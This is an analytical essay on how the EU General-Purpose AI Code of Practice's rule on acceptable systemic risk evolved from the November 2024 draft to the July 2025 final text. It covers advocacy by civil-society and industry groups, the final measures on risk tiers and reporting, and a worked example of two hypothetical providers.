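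Human-rights organisations wanted something similar. CAIDP asked for independent evaluation protocols in its comments on the second draft. WITNESS, which works on human rights and video technology, recalls in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it objected to the third draft's move away from third-party evaluation as the default.

Outside evaluation can work with or without a numerical limit. An evaluator could test whether a company's safeguards keep out 97.5% of criminals, or whether the company has followed its own vaguely worded policy. The demand for outside evaluation was probably easier to build a coalition around than a numerical limit, because a group could support it without believing that anyone can calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

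### Rights, children and transparency

Many civil-society organisations were mainly concerned with which risks companies had to assess. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, focused on fundamental rights and transparency from the first draft onwards (CDT Europe, 2024). The second draft divided risks into "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights. The third draft renamed the second group but kept the division. According to Torchio and Goodger, critics said this made assessing serious harms, such as large-scale discrimination, optional.

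CDT rejected this "two-stage approach" in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that a model that crosses the Act's thresholds for systemic risk is already likely to have more potential for high impact, and it cited a recital under which those thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. CDT therefore also argued from thresholds, using the ones that decide which models the rules cover to make the case for widening the list of harms that those models' providers must examine.

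Child protection groups had the same complaint. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the 5Rights Foundation, told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that the third draft had downgraded three kinds of risk to an appendix of voluntary measures: child sexual abuse material, intimate image abuse and risks to fundamental rights.

CAIDP commented on all three drafts, so its record shows how one group's concerns developed:

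- **First draft.** CAIDP wanted the Code to recognise "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk. It also asked for risk assessments before deployment for all general-purpose models, a much wider scope than the handful of most advanced ones.
- **Second draft.** It counted 30 uses of the phrase "are encouraged" and asked for firm requirements in their place. CAIDP also wanted providers to publish their risk assessments.
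- **Third draft.** It complained that the text had moved further from the spirit of the Act. On transparency, CAIDP objected that providers only had to disclose their contact details.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the social effects of AI and data, also responded to the third draft. Its director, Gaia Marcus, called the Code "a crucial mechanism" for spelling out providers' obligations. Torchio and Goodger later cited the institute for the complaint that the final text gave providers too much leeway in shaping their own compliance. Of the rights-oriented criticisms, this is the closest to the argument about thresholds, because a provider that sets its own limit on risk has that leeway.

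None of these demands conflicts with a numerical limit. A company could assess discrimination and also promise to keep the yearly chance of a pandemic below one in a million. But every group had the same few weeks to comment, and a numerical limit would have helped organisations working on discrimination or child protection less. Such a limit applies only to risks that companies must assess, and these organisations were still trying to get theirs onto the list. The experts in the FLI survey also found thresholds hardest to define for bias and democracy. I suspect these reasons explain much of the difference in priorities.

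### The last months of drafting

From the spring of 2025, the public campaign focused mostly on keeping the text from getting weaker. Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups noticed the Commission becoming much less open around the time of the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati objected that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Groups without that access would have struggled to propose amendments to the rule on acceptable risk because they could not see its current wording.

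On 25 June, more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and CAIDP. They warned that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" (CAIDP, *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*). They also objected that the March draft had made assessments of fundamental rights optional (CADE, *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*). Catelijne Muller, the president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, co-signed an open letter to von der Leyen with the same purpose (ALLAI, *Open Letter*).

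The last request before publication came in early July, when a coalition of civil-society organisations and academics asked for more public transparency, especially about the documents in which providers describe their risk management (MLex, *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code*, 2025). If each provider was going to decide for itself how much risk to accept, outsiders would need those documents to find out what it had decided.

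## How the rule on acceptable risk changed from draft to draft

The drafters published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025, and they rewrote the rule on acceptable risk each time. No version set a maximum probability of harm. The versions differ in who chooses the limit, how they may express it, and whether the same limit applies to all providers.

All four versions rely on tiers, or levels of danger. A provider describes the tiers in its Framework, works out which one its model has reached, and matches its safeguards to that tier.

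| Version | Who sets the limit | In what terms | Common to all providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Each provider, though the drafters asked whether a standard was emerging | Severity of the model's capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk | Left open |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Each provider, following AI Office guidance where available | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, or scale and type of use | Yes, "where possible" |
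| Third draft, March 2025 | Each provider, in line with recognised best practice or AI Office guidance where available | Measurable tiers for four main risks, with numerical risk estimates as one option | No |
| Final text, July 2025 | Each provider | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition | No |

### November 2024: tiers of severity

Under Sub-Measure 9.3 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a provider would sort its model's dangerous capabilities, dangerous tendencies and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to cover risk that would be "intolerable" without appropriate safeguards. Measure 12 required the provider to use safeguards to keep risk below the intolerable level and to describe how it would reduce the risk further.

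The drafters did not specify the tiers. In a box of open questions, they asked what the tiers should be and whether a standard or consensus was already forming. They also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since the AI Act defines risk by both severity and probability. A tier based on severity alone would treat a model that can help design a pathogen the same way whether only ten vetted scientists or anyone could use it, even though the risk is much lower in the first case.

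Elsewhere in the draft, Sub-Measure 9.1 required providers to identify the pathways from a model to harm and the probability of harm through each. The drafters came closer to a probability limit in the opening principles, where they suggested that performance indicators could lead a provider either to reduce a serious danger or to show convincingly that it was "extremely rare". They put no figure on "extremely rare", and the sentence created no duty because they offered it as an illustration of proportionality. They repeated the sentence in December and deleted it in March, when they abandoned the indicators.

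The intolerable level was also less strict than the word suggests. Each provider had to write down when it would stop developing or deploying a model. Under Sub-Measure 14.2, it also had to write down the conditions for continuing, which could include "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". A provider could therefore have met its own condition for stopping and still released the model because it judged the benefits to be greater. The March rules on acceptance contained no such exception. A provider that found a risk unacceptable had to reduce it to an acceptable level and repeat the risk analysis before proceeding.

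### December 2024: a common scale

The European Commission's second draft replaced "tiers of severity" with "risk tiers". Measure 4.2 required providers to describe and justify tiers for every systemic risk they identified, including at least one unacceptable tier for each. Providers could set a numerical limit by defining tiers in terms of expected harm, but they did not have to. They could instead define tiers by capabilities or scenarios, and Measure 8.2 allowed them to estimate risk in numbers or in words.

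Measure 4.2 also went further towards a shared limit than any other version. Where possible, providers would define their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They would also follow any AI Office guidance on tiers, including on which level of risk was unacceptable. The AI Office could therefore have set a limit for all signatories by publishing guidance, although the measure did not require it to.

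A common scale does not have to be numerical. Suppose one company places a model in its unacceptable tier for cyberattacks if it adds more than EUR 1 billion a year in expected damage, and another does so if the model can break into a well-defended bank without help. The same model could be unacceptable at the first company and acceptable at the second, and the AI Office would struggle to tell which company was being more careful. If both used the same five levels of hacking ability, the office could compare the companies without anyone calculating a probability.

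The drafters said they had gathered scattered requirements and clarified the role of the tiers because some respondents had found the scope and structure of the Framework unclear. They did not explain where the common scale came from. It may have followed from their own question in November about an emerging standard.

The numbers in this draft concerned procedure. One performance indicator set a target for providers to define and explain an unacceptable tier for 100% of identified risks. Another set a target for 80% of evaluations for the highest tier to be state of the art. A provider could have met the first target with very lenient tiers.

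Most of industry's published reactions were about other matters or very general. CCIA Europe (2024), a technology trade association, said the draft would jeopardise trade secrets and threaten the security of models. Model providers wrote a joint paper marked "confidential", *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which later appeared in the German parliament's lobby register. In it, they thanked the chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft and acknowledged some clarifications. Another industry paper in the register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, called for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures".

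### March 2025: more measurement, no common scale

The European Commission's third draft introduced the term "systemic risk acceptance criteria". Measure II.1.2 required providers to define these criteria for every systemic risk they identified. For four selected types of risk, the criteria had to include measurable risk tiers, with at least one tier for unacceptable risk. These types were cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

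The drafters removed the common scale, explaining that it "contradicted the flexibility" that the same measure gave providers to define tiers in different ways. The two were in tension, as the example of the two companies shows, but the drafters could have resolved this by prescribing one kind of tier for everyone. The December wording had already softened the conflict by asking for a common scale only "where possible". Their explanation shows that they put flexibility ahead of comparability, but it doesn't give their reason for doing so.

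The drafters also made tiers optional for risks outside the selected four, where tiers "may not be appropriate, as indicated in stakeholder feedback". They removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the selected list, so tiers were no longer compulsory for it. They called some of the removed risks serious but said that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, addressed them better. CAIDP and other rights groups objected. So did seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. In a letter reported in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they criticised the "suddenly entirely voluntary" assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

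On measurement, the third draft was more demanding than the second:

- **Estimates.** Measure II.4.1 required numerical estimates of risk "where possible and appropriate". One of the drafters' examples was a statement that a model has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses.
- **Indicators.** For the four selected risks, providers had to make their best efforts to express their estimates through quantitative indicators that track a model's progress towards each tier.
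- **Link to harm.** Providers had to explain how they had chosen each tier and how it related to a harmful outcome, for example by describing a scenario.
- **Safety margin.** Providers had to leave room for error, in numbers where possible. The margin had to reflect how accurate similar assessments had been in the past and how much a model might improve after release.

A provider could follow all of this and still have no numerical limit on risk. The drafters gave two sample tiers. In one, a model can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's cyber organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. In the other, a model sabotages the development of future models. Neither sample includes a probability, and the drafters stressed that they were illustrating a tier's structure, not endorsing the content.

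The drafters removed all the performance indicators, and the European Commission wrote that participants should not expect them back. In their notes, the drafters repeatedly called the indicators "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without serving its purpose. They also rejected an indicator based on engineering hours, because it did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would not have been sufficient anyway. The objection about gaming applies to numerical targets for procedure. A company could game a maximum probability of harm differently, by choosing favourable assumptions until its estimate fell below the limit.

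The December draft required providers to forecast when their models would reach each tier. The March draft narrowed this to forecasting dangerous capabilities, because participants had pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. The same difficulty affects any limit on the probability of harm, but the drafters evidently did not consider it decisive, since they still wanted numerical estimates of risk where possible.

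Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, was among the commentators who welcomed the new acceptance rule. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it said Measure II.1.2 would make release decisions more transparent. But it objected to three of the four selected risks, arguing that only cyber offence could be measured and mitigated with specific, plausible scenarios in mind. This was a serious objection to the rule's scope, because a duty to define measurable tiers achieves little if nobody agrees how to measure the risk. Hugging Face also complained that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. It suggested moving the three risks to the optional list until the next review.

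Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* criticised the draft for leaving the hardest questions open, and counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the Safety and Security section. In its example test, 100 copies of an AI system each try to plan the construction of a nuclear fusion device and order the parts, and someone must decide whether the company should pause training if six succeed, or if 60 do. The magazine feared that officials at the AI Office would end up deciding. Under Measure II.1.2, the provider would have had to answer first, in its Framework, but the AI Office could still have judged the answer inadequate. The magazine was not simply asking for a number, since it conceded that fixing the answers now could lock in the wrong rules.

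### Who influenced the wording

The drafters' notes show that feedback changed the text. The drafters cited it when they made tiers optional for some risks and narrowed the forecasts. In the clearest case, a November rule required companies to give the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. Some respondents called this onerous. The drafters accepted that it could lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff researched systemic risks, and removed the rule in December.

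The notes do not identify who gave the feedback. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked participants what kind of organisation they represented and which working groups they had joined, so the AI Office could probably sort the comments by sector. The drafters publicly referred only to "stakeholders" and "respondents". The complaint about internal reports probably came from companies, since it concerned their own decision-making.

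Publication dates can rule out some explanations for the changes, since a request published after a change cannot have caused it. A request that came before a similar change is only weak evidence of influence. For example, the November 2024 draft included systemic risk indicators in Sub-Measure 9.2, but the drafters dropped the concept in December. SaferAI published its framework in February 2025, with "key risk indicators" that warn of danger. The third draft, published a month later, contained "systemic risk indicators", which the drafters said they had "re-introduced". SaferAI may have encouraged them to restore the concept, but they did not get it from SaferAI's framework.

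The change from "tiers of severity" to "risk tiers" can also be explained without an outside request. The drafters had themselves questioned the word "severity" in November, and the Act's definition of risk supported the change.

A draft and an advocacy text can also match because both drew on the same source. "Intolerable" appears in both the first draft and the Future of Life Institute's survey of experts, which came out on the same day. AI companies had already used the word in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and the drafters later referred to these commitments. The tier in the November draft is very similar, so its wording may owe more to the companies' promises than to any advocacy group.

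The drafters may not have needed outside prompting to require, in March, that each tier be linked to a harmful outcome. Markus Anderljung had co-written a paper on risk thresholds before he became a vice-chair, and the requirement resembles the paper's idea of using risk to help set capability thresholds.

Of industry's requests, the one for "less prescriptive Measures" best matches a change in the drafts, the removal of the common scale in the name of flexibility. But the request is so broad that it would match almost any loosening of the text. After the first draft, participants had also stressed balancing clear commitments with flexibility, according to the European Commission, which did not attribute the point to industry alone.

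Companies could also make their case in other ways, including through the provider workshops and national governments. The Bundestag's lobby register lists the German economics ministry as a recipient of industry papers on the Code, and member states discussed the drafts with the chairs through the AI Board. A company could have objected to the common scale in any of these settings without any public record, and an advocacy group could also have defended it unrecorded in a working-group meeting.

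Industry's comments after March do not settle the matter either. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper, raises no objection to acceptance criteria or tiers, apart from a general complaint that the commitments overlap. It mainly objects to compulsory external assessment, detailed qualifications for evaluation teams, and the reporting of near misses. In May, EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, joined a statement that also singled out compulsory third-party involvement and complex reporting. Companies may never have minded the tiers, or they may equally have stopped complaining because the common scale was gone.

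Counting only the requests that succeeded would also be misleading. *Key Considerations* recommended taking harmful manipulation off the list of selected risks, arguing that this risk depends mostly on how a model is built into a product. Hugging Face wanted the same change for its own reasons. The drafters kept manipulation on the list in July and still required outside evaluation in some circumstances.

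Pressure for flexibility probably helped to remove the common scale, since the drafters gave flexibility as their reason and industry was asking for it at the time. There is no good evidence that a particular company or association was responsible. The drafters' notes on tiers, estimates and acceptance don't mention any request for a numerical limit on risk, so it is unclear whether the drafters considered and rejected one or never had a concrete proposal to consider.

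### What remained in July 2025

The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) kept most of the structure of the March rule. Each provider still sets and justifies its own acceptance criteria, with measurable tiers for the four main risks and a safety margin. As CSET explains, the provider must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the estimates with criteria it defined in advance. The chapter did not restore the common scale or the performance indicators.

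Three changes after March made the rule less favourable to numerical limits. The March draft gave priority to quantitative estimates where they were possible, whereas the final July text allows quantitative and qualitative estimates without giving priority to either. Under the March draft, a provider could define a tier purely by expected harm or by a numerical estimate of risk. The final text requires every tier to refer to the model's capabilities and makes a risk estimate optional. It also no longer requires providers to label a tier as unacceptable, and instead requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, though providers must still decide whether their risks are acceptable.

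Hadrien Valembois of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group that represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, praised the Code's "additional flexibility" in Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), but did not specifically mention the acceptance criteria. The drafters explained earlier changes in notes beneath the measures. The final chapter has no such notes, so it does not explain why they dropped the preference for numbers or the unacceptable tier.

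## What the final chapter requires and who decides

Under the final Safety and Security chapter, a signatory has to estimate a model's systemic risks, compare them with criteria it has already written down, and hold the model back if the risks are not acceptable. It then has to explain its reasoning to the AI Office. The signatory still chooses what level of risk is acceptable, but several rules restrict how it can express and apply that choice, so the drafters did not leave risk tolerance entirely to its qualitative judgment.

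### Estimating the risk

Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* specifies the same four main risks as the March draft. Every signatory must examine these and any other systemic risks it identifies. For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios, tests the model, gathers outside information such as records of past incidents, and works out how the model could lead to harm. Measure 3.4 then requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of that harm.

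The estimate can be in numbers, bands or words. The chapter's examples are a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", an "unlikely" probability paired with a "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. One company could therefore call a cyber risk "unlikely, high impact" while another estimated a 0.1–1% annual chance of EUR 1–10 billion in damage from the same risk. Both estimates would satisfy the measure, but an outsider could compare only the second with a numerical limit.

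Measure 3.4 allows companies to estimate risk with a rating that contains no numbers, although Campos expected them to start with orders of magnitude or intervals. Some commentators describe this duty as more numerical than it is. Henry Papadatos, a co-author of SaferAI's framework, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that risk estimation "quantifies" probability and severity, although he lists the qualitative formats later in the article.

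Most companies had not been estimating the actual risk, even in words. Papadatos points out that they typically compared test results with capability thresholds instead. As late as December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no provider that expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

Measure 3.4 also requires "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. If numerical risk models became clearly better than verbal ratings, a company that still wrote "moderate" would find it harder to argue that its method was state of the art. Campos expects the AI Office to revise the term's meaning from time to time. For now, the argument against verbal ratings is limited because Measure 3.4 itself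 gives one as an example of an adequate estimate.

### Setting the acceptance criteria

Measure 4.1 governs the comparison between the estimated risk and what the company will accept. For each systemic risk, the signatory normally defines tiers that meet three conditions:

- They describe what the model can do. The company may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
- They are measurable.
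- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The chapter does not define "measurable". Campos took it to mean that a company must name a test score in advance for every risk. A score would certainly qualify, but a pass-or-fail test, such as whether the model completes a simulated break-in without help, probably would too. A tier defined only as "dangerous cyber capabilities" would not, because two competent testers could disagree about whether a model had reached it.

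According to the glossary, each tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk". A capability tier is therefore supposed to represent an amount of risk, but the company does not have to state that amount as a number.

A company can use other criteria instead of tiers only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the specified four. For example, if a company worries that employers will screen job applicants with its model and that the model will discriminate on a large scale, it could set a maximum gap between the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women instead of using capability tiers. It could not set only a maximum yearly probability for a pandemic. Companies therefore have the most freedom to use a stand-alone numerical threshold for risks outside the specified four.

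Besides choosing the tiers, the signatory must describe how it uses them to reach a decision, and justify why this method ensures that each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. The overall risk is hard to assess if the company describes its tiers in words instead of numbers. If three independent disasters each have a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is just under 0.3%. But three risks rated "moderate" have no definite total, and the chapter does not explain how to combine them.

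The company must also apply a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk, errors in its assessments, and safeguards that fail or that users bypass. Suppose a company's tier begins at 70% on a test of hacking ability. If its past tests understated models' abilities by about 5 percentage points, and improvements after release typically added another 8, it could treat the tier as reached at 57%. A company that defines its tier in words can do something similar, for instance by counting a break-in as unaided even if the model needed one hint.

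Measure 4.1 requires both the tiers and the margin to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A recital adds that signatories should interpret every measure in light of that purpose. A company that set its only tier so high that no foreseeable model could reach it would have followed the format without defining an appropriate tier. But the chapter does not specify where a company must set its tiers within the wide range between that extreme and a cautious level.

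### Proceeding or stopping

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before going ahead. This means withholding the model, restricting access to it or withdrawing it from the market, as necessary. The signatory must also add safeguards, then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable.

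The measure contains no exception for a very useful model or for a company whose competitors have already released something similar. A company might still consider either factor when it sets its criteria, because the chapter does not define "acceptable", but it would then have to defend that choice in its justification.

Campos thought Measure 4.2 would end a practice he saw in Anthropic's safety policy, under which the company could respond to a crossed threshold with temporary safeguards if the permanent ones were not ready. The wording does not clearly support him. The measure lets a company proceed if temporary safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, with a margin for their possible failure. It prohibits proceeding while the company's own assessment still shows an unacceptable risk.

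### Fixing the criteria in advance

According to CSET (2025), the chapter's critical feature is that providers define their criteria beforehand, so that they "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions". This safeguard is important because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 1.1, the company must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and it gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

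CSET's description is a little too strong, however. Measure 1.3 lets a signatory update its Framework "as appropriate", and in some circumstances requires it to. The signatory must record how and why it made each change, with a version number and a date, but the measure sets no separate waiting period for revisions. It is unclear whether revising an existing Framework a few days before a launch would break the two-week rule.

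According to Campos, Anthropic changed the definition of one of its safety levels ten days before it released Claude Opus 4, so that the level no longer covered theft of the model by insiders. He suspected that the company had found the original standard too difficult to meet in time. The Code did not yet apply, and the change concerned protection against theft, not a limit on harm. A signatory could not make such a change today without the AI Office knowing.

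In the Framework, the company must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier its existing models have reached. This makes it easier to spot when a company revises a tier for its own convenience. If a company forecasts that it will reach a tier in the spring and then redefines the tier in March, the AI Office can see both the forecast and the change.

### Reporting the reasons

The Framework contains the company's general rules: its tiers and other criteria, its reasons for choosing them, and an outline of the safeguards each tier would require. The company must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

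The Model Report applies those rules to a particular model. Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might write that its justification fails if criminals find a reliable way around the model's restrictions. The company must also explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators' findings influenced it.

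Under Measure 7.3, the report includes the risk estimates and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. This comparison is close to what a numerical limit would require. In the earlier worked example, safeguards had to remove 97.5% of the added risk, and a regulator could check that only by comparing the model with and without them. But here too, the company can make the comparison in words instead of numbers. The report must also contain the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can examine some of the underlying evidence as well as the conclusions.

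The AI Office may have little time to read a company's report on a model before the public gets access to the model. The company has to provide the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can delay the full version by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith, but it must immediately send an interim report that includes its justification for releasing the model. Signatories commit to creating the report before release, so ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* is wrong to complain that the Code requires no model-specific reporting before deployment. However, the Code doesn't guarantee the AI Office any time to read the report before release.

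The public sees much less. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, although Papadatos describes publication as mandatory. Companies may also remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises the necessity condition because it significantly reduces outside scrutiny.

### Two providers with the same model

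The rules leave much open. In a hypothetical example, two companies, Alder and Birch, have built identical models, and both are assessing the risk of cyberattacks.

Alder's criterion, stated in words, is that the risk is acceptable as long as the model cannot, without human help, break into a well-defended company's network and shut it down. Alder tests the model on ten simulated networks. The model completes none of the attacks, although it gets through most of the steps in four. As a safety margin, Alder would treat the tier as reached if the model could complete an attack with a single hint from a person, but it always needs at least three. Alder rates the risk "unlikely, high impact" and releases the model.

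Birch uses a numerical criterion and will not release a model that adds more than a 0.1% chance per year of a cyberattack causing over EUR 1 billion of damage. It runs the same tests and gets the same results, then asks experts to estimate the added risk from them. Their estimates range from 0.2% to 0.4% per year. Birch uses the highest estimate to leave a safety margin. That estimate is four times its limit, so it does not release the model.

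Alder's tier has the right form, since it describes a capability that testers can measure and the model hasn't reached. Measure 3.4 permits the verbal estimate. Whether Alder complies therefore depends mainly on its justification. Besides reporting that the model is below the tier, Alder has to explain why a model below the tier poses an acceptable risk. A skilled criminal group might easily supply the few steps that the model gets wrong. Alder complies if it has considered this and has a good answer. Otherwise, it has met the formal conditions of Measure 4.1 but hasn't provided the required justification.

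Birch, the more cautious company, respected Measure 4.2 by stopping, but its acceptance criteria do not follow Measure 4.1. Cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, so Birch must define its tiers by capabilities and may use a risk estimate only as a supplement. A yearly probability alone does not meet this condition, and it is doubtful whether it counts as measurable, since nobody can observe it directly.

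Birch could easily repair the defect by defining two tiers. The first would be completing most of the steps on at least three of the ten networks, and Birch would explain that its experts associate this result with a yearly risk of about 0.1%. The second, higher tier would be completing a whole attack without help. The model has reached only the first tier, so Birch would have the unreached tier it needs and would still hold the model back.

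| Requirement | Alder | Birch, original criterion | Birch, repaired criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of probability and severity | Yes, in words | Yes, in numbers | Yes, in numbers |
| Tiers defined by capabilities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measurable tiers | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| A tier not yet reached | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety margin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Release | Hold back | Hold back |

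Both companies could now comply while making opposite decisions about the same model, even if both used numbers. Suppose Alder had consulted the same experts and also arrived at 0.4%. It could put that figure in its Model Report and still release the model, as long as it justified accepting a risk of that size. Only a common limit would remove the disagreement, though requiring Alder to calculate the risk would make it visible. Without one, the AI Office would still have both reports and could ask why they differ.

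### What the chapter leaves to the provider

Providers judge risks by "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria", as the legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola writes in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The drafters thus left risk tolerance to providers, but calling the providers' judgment "qualitative" is misleading, because a purely impressionistic criterion would fail the requirement for measurable tiers and a company is free to use numbers throughout. Campos also concluded that the text leaves room for quantitative thresholds.

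| Question | Answer in the final chapter |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the acceptable level of risk? | The provider |
| Must the provider state that level as a number? | No |
| May it use numbers? | Yes, but for the four specified risks only alongside capabilities |
| Must its tiers be measurable? | Yes |
| Must it set its criteria before release? | Yes, though it can revise them |
| Must it give reasons? | Yes, to the AI Office |

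*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) wrongly states that the Code mandates "measurable risk tiers, unacceptable risk thresholds, and quantitative risk indicators". The final text includes only the measurable tiers; the other two were in the March draft. The paper quotes the final Measure 4.1 accurately but places it next to passages from that draft.

They also describe the Code's "trigger points" as thresholds of training computation. In the chapter, a trigger point is when the company runs a lighter round of tests. The company can define it by computation, but also by time, stage of development or the number of people with access. Their broader criticism, that companies have to measure systemic risk without a concrete method, is sounder.

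Measure 5.1 lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour" as the sixth of eight examples of safety mitigations, which also include filtering training data and giving access only to vetted users. A signatory must choose appropriate mitigations but does not have to use this one, so the measure does not impose a numerical limit on risk, even though the phrase sounds like one.

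Such a guarantee would also cover only the model's behaviour, not the resulting harm. Suppose a developer could prove that its model will give forbidden instructions in response to no more than one in a million requests. With a billion requests a year, this would still allow up to 1,000 forbidden answers. The harm would depend on who received them and what those people did next. The guarantee could be very useful for estimating risk, but a company would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

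The chapter contains other numbers, but none of them limits the probability or severity of harm from a model. It gives companies two to 15 days to report serious incidents, depending on the harm, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Its most detailed figures describe a type of attacker that companies must protect their models against, a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to EUR 1 million.

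Some readers also overstate what a provider gains by following its own criteria. The AI Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, but CSET, Papadatos and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) all write that compliance with the Code brings it, which would give a company's self-chosen limit considerable legal weight. *Regulating AI Agents* does accurately describe the acceptance decision as a combination of capability tiers and a safety margin.

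### Disagreement over who should decide

The chairs and vice-chairs did not publicly explain why they let providers set the acceptable level of risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not connect either to the acceptance criteria. They also recommend that the AI Office keep adding guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

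For now, Papadatos accepts that companies set their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. He thinks thresholds set by regulators would be more consistent, but that they are still difficult to define for every risk because AI risk management is a young field. He wants future regulation to work towards explicit limits like the one in aviation, which he calculates is equivalent to one catastrophic failure per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

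ALLAI is much less willing to trust companies. It regards systemic risks as threats to democracy, safety and the social fabric, and objects to commercial companies deciding which risks are acceptable. It fears a "sliding scale effect", in which companies gradually come to accept more risk. Since companies now have to justify their decisions, ALLAI wants them to also show how a model benefits the public.

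ALLAI holds that all systemic risks are inherently unacceptable, so it is not asking for a numerical threshold. It welcomed the removal of the "unacceptable risk" threshold from the earlier drafts because that threshold implied that risks below it were acceptable. A limit of one in a million per year has the same implication. Someone can therefore strongly oppose leaving the choice to companies and still dislike the alternative that SaferAI prefers. However, ALLAI's position is hard to apply literally, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to eliminate them, and no developer could show that a powerful model has no chance of contributing to a disaster.

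Palumbo (2025) makes a constitutional version of the objection in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*. In its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's highest court held that an institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion to balance competing objectives. Palumbo argues that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, like those in the EU's law on large online platforms, risk breaching this limit because they require companies to make contested political choices that belong to the legislature, with little guidance on how to assess the risks.

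Deciding how great a chance of disaster the public should bear in return for more capable models looks like a political choice. Palumbo's argument is strongest for values such as civic discourse, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Deaths from a pandemic are easier to define, but measuring them more precisely would not settle how small the chance of a pandemic should be. Having the Commission choose the number instead of companies would not satisfy Palumbo, who objects to both making such choices. On this view, Parliament and the member states should set the essential limits in legislation.

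## The arguments for and against a numerical limit

The case for putting a number in the Code rests on four claims:

1. Society should decide how much risk the public bears, because a company that profits from a release has an interest in the answer.
2. Experts can estimate a model's risk well enough to compare it with a limit.
3. A number constrains a company more than words do.
4. A common number lets the AI Office compare one provider with another.

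If all four claims are true, a regulator should probably set one numerical limit for every provider. But someone who accepts only the second can still want companies to estimate their risks in numbers, and someone who accepts only the first might want a public body to ban certain capabilities outright, without specifying a probability. The second claim matters most, because a limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it.

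### Who should decide

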